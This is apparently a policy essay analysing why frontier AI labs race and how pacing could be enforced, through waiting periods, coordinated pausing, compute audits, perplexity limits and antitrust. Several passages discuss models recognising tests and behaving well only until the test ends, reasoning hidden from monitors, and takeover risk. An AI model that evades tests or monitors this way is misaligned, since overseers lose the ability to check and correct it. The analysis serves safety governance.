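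The episode also tests Amodei's theory of how one careful lab can change the rest, which he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. On the day Amodei proposed the embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised to copy them, but nine weeks later it delivered something smaller. Outsiders still gained access that they would probably not have had otherwise.

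### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei also said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making later models more capable.

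Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be half of a three-month lead. It looks smaller relative to Anthropic's own acceleration. If the company is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, losing six weeks of progress in a year would lower that to about 1.7 times. The real loss is probably less, because Anthropic can keep refining its existing models while the next one is on hold.

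The 14-day wait drew more scorn. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In that comparison, Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that 85 would have been a fairer number. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that after recursive self-improvement takes off, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the level he worries about. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, whereas Amodei had written in his September essay of gaining "an extra year or two".

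Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Over six generations, that adds up to 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits, since researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. So the legal wait, unlike the voluntary one, could give safety research roughly the time Amodei says it needs.

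One would expect this gap from a conditional cooperator. Anthropic waits as long as it can manage alone and asks for a wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. But the gap would fit a company that cared mainly about publicity as well, since such a company would also choose the short wait.

The delay to pretraining is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic gives something up by waiting. Parekh says pretraining was planned for November and is now planned for January. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started in November, but METR's staff can check.

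But the more Anthropic gave up by delaying, the less the delay supports the argument that no lab can slow alone. Like Meta with Muse, Anthropic paused to make its own model safer and did not ask other labs to join. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One morning of trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged the delay too small to matter, but it does not support the idea that investors punish any lab that slows down.

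### The dare

Late on September 12, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". In regulatory capture, an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by burdening smaller competitors.

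A lab caught in a collective action problem would also refuse the dare, even if it sincerely wanted all labs to slow together, and Sacks would count it as a fraud. Altman partly accepted the dare anyway. He said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

The suspicion that the labs' proposals serve their own interests deserves a serious answer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the regulatory plans that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis published over five weeks in the summer. All three wanted outside testing before release and a body able to keep dangerous models off the market. Their companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through such a process, and a startup would find it much harder. Limiting the pace of development equally for everyone would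 also keep today's leaders ahead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed deliberate pacing in September but insisted that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities".

The three plans, however, cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so most startups would be exempt. A limit on only the most capable models would also hurt the leading labs most, because their competitors could use the time to catch up. Whether pacing entrenches the big labs depends on how the rule is written, so the drafts they promote are better evidence of whether they mean what they say than their refusal to slow down first.

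### What the labs lobby for

A lab stuck in a race it dislikes should want a law that binds its rivals, and should spend money and influence to get one. Its private requests are especially revealing because they bring it no publicity.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

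In the summer Amodei had asked for a much stronger measure, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. The agency would have had the power from its first day to block a model's release immediately. Under the leaked bill, officials would have had to convince a judge first, which is hard to do quickly when the danger is new and the company holds the evidence.

These terms don't fit capture as Sacks described it, because unlicensed evaluators and a high bar for government action would help startups as well as Anthropic. They better fit another self-interested motive, getting a mild national law passed before someone passes a strict one. The override of state laws also fits that motive.

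A sincere lab might also have written a mild bill because nothing stronger could pass. Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans in Congress had followed Trump in resisting regulation, and that legislation had largely stalled. By November, Democrats had won both chambers and were due to take over in January, and Amodei's essay that month asked for more, including the legal waiting period. He also opposed any broad override of state laws, a position Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

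The defense is weaker, though, because a stronger bill was already before Congress in October. A lab that wanted its rivals bound could have backed that bill, or at least asked for more than it expected to get. Anthropic toughened its public position after the leak and the election, when a tougher position was also easier to hold. Its lobbying in the new Congress will be better evidence of what it wants than either document.

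A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would advocate international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that meant slower progress. He also supported mandatory national safety requirements and cooperation with other labs, with or without government help. But the federal framework he described would only measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. It included testing, incident reports and stronger cybersecurity, none of which would necessarily slow development.

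Musk doubted that government officials without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model should be released. He suggested in the summer that competitors review each other's models for a week or two, since they have an incentive to keep one another honest. But they also have an incentive to find fault with a rival's product, and a review before release would not limit how fast a lab trains its next model.

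Nearly everything the labs asked for before November would help the government judge whether a model is safe. Those measures could slow development if regulators often said no. But a lab whose main problem was the race itself would probably ask for a limit on speed. The first numerical limit was Amodei's waiting period, which he proposed eleven weeks after the declarations.

### How the predictions fared

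If disagreement about risk had been the main obstacle, labs whose leaders were convinced of the danger would have slowed down and the others would have carried on. Meta did carry on, but at the labs with convinced leaders, that belief changed what the labs did much less than what they said, even allowing for models already in training. OpenAI matched the record that Anthropic set in November, and the clearest deliberate slowdown was a six-week delay at Anthropic.

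The collective action explanation fits the evidence better here. It predicts that a lab convinced of the risk will take small steps alone and reserve large ones for a joint agreement, which closely matches the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days. It also predicts that labs will open themselves to inspection, because rivals won't return restraint they can't see. Anthropic went some way toward this. OpenAI's narrow pilot fits badly, unless the company feared that its secrets would reach competitors. The lobbying fits worst, because a lab that wanted to slow down but was held back by competition would be unlikely to circulate a bill weaker than the one already proposed.

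The record makes more sense if the leaders want some slowing but not a great deal. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It might be infeasible because rivals would not join it, but he finds it undesirable partly because of what AI could do for people and because he thinks it can be built safely. Both of those reasons would remain even if every rival agreed to stop. Competition may well explain why Anthropic waits 14 days instead of 90, but Amodei's own judgment of the risks and benefits explains why he isn't asking anyone to stop.

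## Which policies each explanation calls for

A policy aimed at only one cause of the race would leave the others in place. An enforceable agreement might lengthen Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, but it would not persuade Amodei that a pause is desirable.

| Cause | What would help | What would do little by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the risk | Evidence that could change minds, such as evaluations, incident investigations and agreed warning signs; failing that, a law that binds the unconvinced | Treaties and inspectors, which doubters have no reason to accept |
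| Collective action problem | Verification, penalties for cheating, and legal room for competitors to make agreements | More warnings to people who already accept the danger |
| Misjudged interest | Joint analysis by experts from rival countries, and dialogue between their governments | Threats, which make each side more afraid of the other |
| Externality | Liability for harm, and regulation | Agreements among the labs, which leave out the people who would bear the loss |

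### How large a penalty has to be

In the two-lab example, p is the chance of catastrophe if either lab races. At p = 0.3, a lab that races against a slowing rival expects 8.4, compared with 6 if it slows down too. A penalty on racing of more than 2.4 would therefore keep two slowing labs from switching to racing. But if the rival races, a lab expects 5.6 from racing and 1.4 from slowing, so the penalty must exceed 4.2 to make slowing the best choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty between 2.4 and 4.2, the labs are in a stag hunt and might still both race because they don't trust each other.

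| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty that stops a lab from cheating on a slowing rival | Above 4.8 | Above 2.4 | None needed |
| Penalty that makes slowing best whatever the rival does | Above 5.4 | Above 4.2 | Above 2.4 |
| Payoff if both slow, and if both race | 6 and 7.2 | 6 and 5.6 | 6 and 3.2 |
| Would the lab support the rule? | No | Yes | Yes |

A lab that puts p at 0.1 would oppose the rule, because a shared slowdown would leave it 1.2 worse off. A lab that puts p at 0.6 needs only assurance that its rival is slowing.

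The penalties in the table are expected values, so a regulator that catches half of all cheats has to set fines twice as high. It can also collect nothing after a catastrophe, and at p = 0.3 a lone racer has a 70% chance of ending up with 12. Even a regulator that confiscated all 12 would have to catch more than 29% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable. Verification can therefore work without being perfect, but no fine is big enough if the regulator catches only one cheat in five.

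A worried lab could also pay a doubtful one to slow down. If both slow down, the doubtful lab, at 0.1, loses 1.2 and the worried lab, at 0.6, gains 2.8, so any payment between 1.2 and 2.8 would leave both better off. In practice, a company that paid its competitor to hold back would risk an antitrust case.

### What a wrong diagnosis wastes

Officials who mistake a disagreement for a collective action problem might spend years designing inspections for an agreement that the lab with a risk estimate of 0.1 refuses to sign. They might also mistake a collective action problem for a disagreement, and commission another report on the danger for leaders who already accept it. That report could help a little, since raising both labs' estimates from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the gain from cheating from 2.4 to 1.2, but without a penalty the labs would still race.

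If the problem is an externality, neither evidence nor inspections would be enough. Two labs that agree on p = 0.2 prefer that both race. But a binding rule would leave each only 0.4 worse off, so they might not oppose it strongly.

Evidence may have to come before agreement, because a lab that puts p below 0.25 would not want any agreement to slow development. Above 0.25, the higher the lab's estimate, the lower the penalty needed. Anthropic's lobbying has followed roughly this order, according to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so strict laws might have missed the real ones. Anthropic instead backed laws that required labs to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents, hoping this information would provide the evidence for stricter laws. By June 2026 he thought that evidence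 existed, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were a real danger to cybersecurity.

Evidence does change some minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people reconsidered how soon they expected very powerful AI after METR reported in November that Anthropic was speeding up. One of the people it covers, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. But none of the people Mowshowitz names there runs a frontier lab, and evidence that Anthropic redacted can't be expected to persuade doubters.

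Waiting for proof before preparing would also be a mistake, because the decisive evidence could be a disaster. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects that politicians will soon want to slow AI down. If nobody has worked out a careful way to do it, he thinks they will choose a crude one, such as shutting down one or two labs or banning new models.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

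Labs that disagree about today's danger might still agree on what would change their minds. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, and other developers would be notified and stop work on similar models. They would also hold back related research and restrict access to similar models already in use. Work would resume once the developers understood the capability and had adequate safeguards in place.

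Suppose a doubtful lab puts p at 0.1 today. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the next model will fail a test of whether it can escape human control, and it would raise p to 0.4 if it did. At 0.4 the lab would prefer a shared slowdown, by 6 to 4.8, so it can sign the agreement now without giving up anything it expects to want. A more worried lab thinks a failure is more likely, and it gets a commitment from the doubtful lab, which would not have agreed to an immediate pause.

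Coordinated pausing also reduces the disadvantage of testing honestly. A lab that has to stop alone after a bad result has a reason not to search thoroughly for problems. If its rivals have to stop too, finding a problem sets it back much less relative to them.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. Labs would probably argue most about these two questions, because the answers determine who has to stop. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it is easy to agree to that when "sufficiently" is undefined.

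Tests could also miss the danger, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only until the test is over. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to get better at recognizing tests. A developer also cannot restrict access to a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Checking on training that is easy to hide

A lab can disguise a training run, but the chips it uses can't do another job at the same time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) therefore propose making labs account for all their computing power, instead of sending inspectors to look for a forbidden run. A lab would log every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. It would then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

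Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those the lab had classified as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If disguised forbidden work made up a tenth of that category, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one disguised project, though the auditor would still have to recognize it as forbidden.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand determined cheating. A lab could use outside computing power that never appears in its logs, or describe capabilities research as safety research. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the lab's computing power, a lab allowed to spend 15% on capabilities research could be spending 21%. That would be serious cheating, but still far below the 64% in their example of a lab with no limit.

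Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI) by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set stronger limits.

The scheme suits labs whose chips the auditor already knows about, but it could not find a data center that a foreign government had built in secret. Finding one would require records of chip sales, intelligence about large electricity users, or informants. A slowdown among American labs would therefore be easier to verify than one that included China. If China were included, governments would probably have to accept a higher risk of missing violations.

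### Why computing power is an imperfect measure

Many proposed rules for AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. But Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Better algorithms let a lab get more from the same computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a lab could stay at the frontier without ever crossing the threshold, even if nothing limited the speed of its research.

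Since June, Anthropic has wanted the threshold lowered to 10^25 operations. That would help only for a while. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years.

Dean and Larsen's cap largely avoids this problem because it covers all the computing power a lab spends on making AI more capable, including experiments, and not just one training run. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, goes further and argues that AI itself caused less than half of the speed-up at Anthropic, compared with METR's guess of 80%. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to

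(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Under this formula, cutting research from 64% to 15% of a lab's computing would slow software progress by almost half, even with the same amount of labor. The true effect would probably be larger, because AI systems now do part of that labor and need computing power to do it.

### Limiting capabilities directly

On November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested a different measure, pretraining loss. This is how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining alone, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. (Perplexity is the same measure in another form.) Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, which makes the proposal more credible than another endorsement of pacing.

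He expects AI to gain further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test data falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he proposes that labs agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a specific safety milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for current monitoring methods, which rely on reading a model's written reasoning.

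Such a limit could take effect soon. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

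In a December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and welcomes shared measures, but thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit based on loss misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practice tasks for rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports nearly the same loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, 0.904 and 0.902, but on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

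A lab could also make its model's loss look worse with little harm to its business, because customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

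Finally, a limit on pretraining alone might push labs toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, the smallest of four recent models scored 3.19 for misaligned behavior and the largest scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan admits this is weak evidence, because the largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. OpenAI worries instead about stronger pretraining, which can let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read.

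Anthropic has an interest in this argument. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token, so a crude perplexity limit applied to both companies would stop Anthropic sooner. But the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 uses the losses of OpenAI's own models, and Larsen and colleagues, who support Pachocki's idea, agree that a lasting slowdown would need to limit more than pretraining.

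Kaplan would have labs keep loss as an early warning and add a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results on models that outsiders can't use. Together, these measures would be harder to game than a single number, but they might be harder to agree on, since each lab could argue for giving more weight to the measures on which it was furthest from the limit.

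Another weakness of any cap on what labs may build is that researchers can keep discovering better algorithms while it is in force, so a lab that broke it could advance very quickly. If these unused algorithms raised a lone racer's prize in the two-lab example from 12 to 18, the penalty needed to stop cheating at p = 0.3 would rise from 2.4 to 6.6. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms. They still think Pachocki's limit would do more good than harm as long as a reasonable third party enforced it, though his proposal doesn't mention third-party enforcement.

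### What the law could require

Leicht distinguishes three ways of pacing AI. Input limits restrict resources such as computing power, safety gates require labs to pass a test before continuing, and speed limits restrict how much progress they can make in a given time. He wants to combine them because each has practical problems on its own.

The plans that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman published in the summer relied mainly on outside safety tests before release. Amodei's tests covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make these dangers worse. But testing before release doesn't stop a lab from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which is how recursive self-improvement would happen. Amodei's plan also applied only to models above a computing threshold, a kind of measure that Kaplan now considers unreliable.

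Amodei's November essay goes further. Stanton lists its five principles for legislation:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
- Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators.
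- A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a much stronger model can help improve its successors, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The risk assessments and incident reports could change doubters' minds. Mandatory testing would restrain labs that remain unconvinced, and evaluators could assure each lab that its rivals were complying. The last two principles address the race most directly, because they would slow every lab at once. Amodei's reason for wanting a law is close to the unilateralist's curse, since he thinks one careless company could endanger the public even if most others were careful.

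As Stanton reports them, the five principles barely cover liability, so a lab that followed the rules might still pay only part of the cost of a disaster. They also depend on politics, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress enacted. States may matter more in the meantime. According to Lotz, Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could usually be stricter.

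OpenAI has taken a different route since the summer. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman hopes the field will agree on common limits, and sees Pachocki's proposal as a way to advance the safety standards that labs promised under the White House Accord. An industry standard could arrive much sooner than a law, but it would not bind a lab that refused to join, and it would be more exposed to antitrust suits. Hassabis has endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan, but Google had not joined the exchange of loss figures by early December. Mowshowitz wants Google to publish its own figures.

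### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a coordinated pause could fall into that category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

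The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, since the law requires proof of an agreement, and high if the labs sign a formal pact. Separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor are easier to defend than a pact, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause last would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

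Labs in a prisoner's dilemma are in the worst legal position because they need penalties to slow down. Labs in a stag hunt could slow down without penalties if each published its own figures, saw that the others were slowing, and independently decided to do the same.

A court might not accept safety as a defense to an antitrust claim. An engineers' society once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI labs, since the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

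Subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, six days after the labs' leaders endorsed a slower pace. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers alleged this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. On Felstead's account of the law, they would have to show more than similar public statements, and November's record-setting models make a conspiracy to hold back look unlikely. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and the subscribers filed this one before any lab had announced a slowdown.

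Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Most of the antitrust experts who responded in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors.

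Guidance could make it safer to share test results or design a verification scheme. It would give less protection to a binding pact, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required labs to stop at specified levels of capability, stopping would not be a conspiracy. But he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

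### Would a slowdown protect incumbents?

Companies that want to form a cartel also have reason to say that limiting competition serves the public. Labs that agreed to slow down could save money on research and worry less about losing customers to one another. Felstead therefore wants any permission to be narrow, with conditions that keep labs from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

The limit could be designed to remove much of the benefit to incumbents. A cartel usually raises prices by selling less. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a lab's computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The labs would sell more of their existing products and still compete on price and service, though they would compete less to invent better ones.

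A leading lab would give up more by supporting a fixed ceiling on capability than by asking for equal cuts in speed, because only the ceiling lets followers catch up. A public body should decide when to lift either limit, since the labs might want to keep it after the danger had passed.

### The cost of delay

A slowdown would postpone AI's benefits, including medical treatments that could save lives. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much safer it would make AI. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A one-year delay gives up a fiftieth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. For someone who counts only the next ten years, the threshold is about 10 percentage points. A seriously ill person could therefore reasonably oppose a delay that a young parent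 supports, even if they agree about the risk.

Faster regulatory approval could recover some of the time lost to a slowdown. Amodei's June essay notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and argues that AI could safely shorten this by predicting toxicity or replacing some experiments. If regulators cut a year from the process, that might offset the delay to a new drug from a one-year AI slowdown. It would not help with benefits that need no approval, such as better software.

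Leicht also argues that a moderate slowdown now could prevent a much longer one later. If AI advances so fast that politicians panic, they might nationalize the labs or put security agencies in charge of who can build and use AI. This is speculative, but it gives people who want AI to advance quickly a reason to support pacing, even if they doubt the catastrophic risks.

### Measures that help under every explanation

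Some policies are worth adopting before anyone knows which explanation is right. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. If every lab had to report such figures to an independent auditor, doubters would have better evidence about the danger, and labs willing to slow down could check whether their rivals were doing so. Regulators could also use the figures to set rules and assign liability.

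Mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and an agreement now on which test results should trigger a pause would help in the same way. A lab that expects its models to pass the tests has little reason to refuse such an agreement. Even a government that doubts the danger could accept these measures, since they wouldn't slow anyone down until something went wrong.

Openness can increase risk, because a lab that learns its rival is close behind might cut back on safety to stay ahead, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. The auditor could therefore keep the detailed figures confidential and publish only whether each lab was within the agreed limit.
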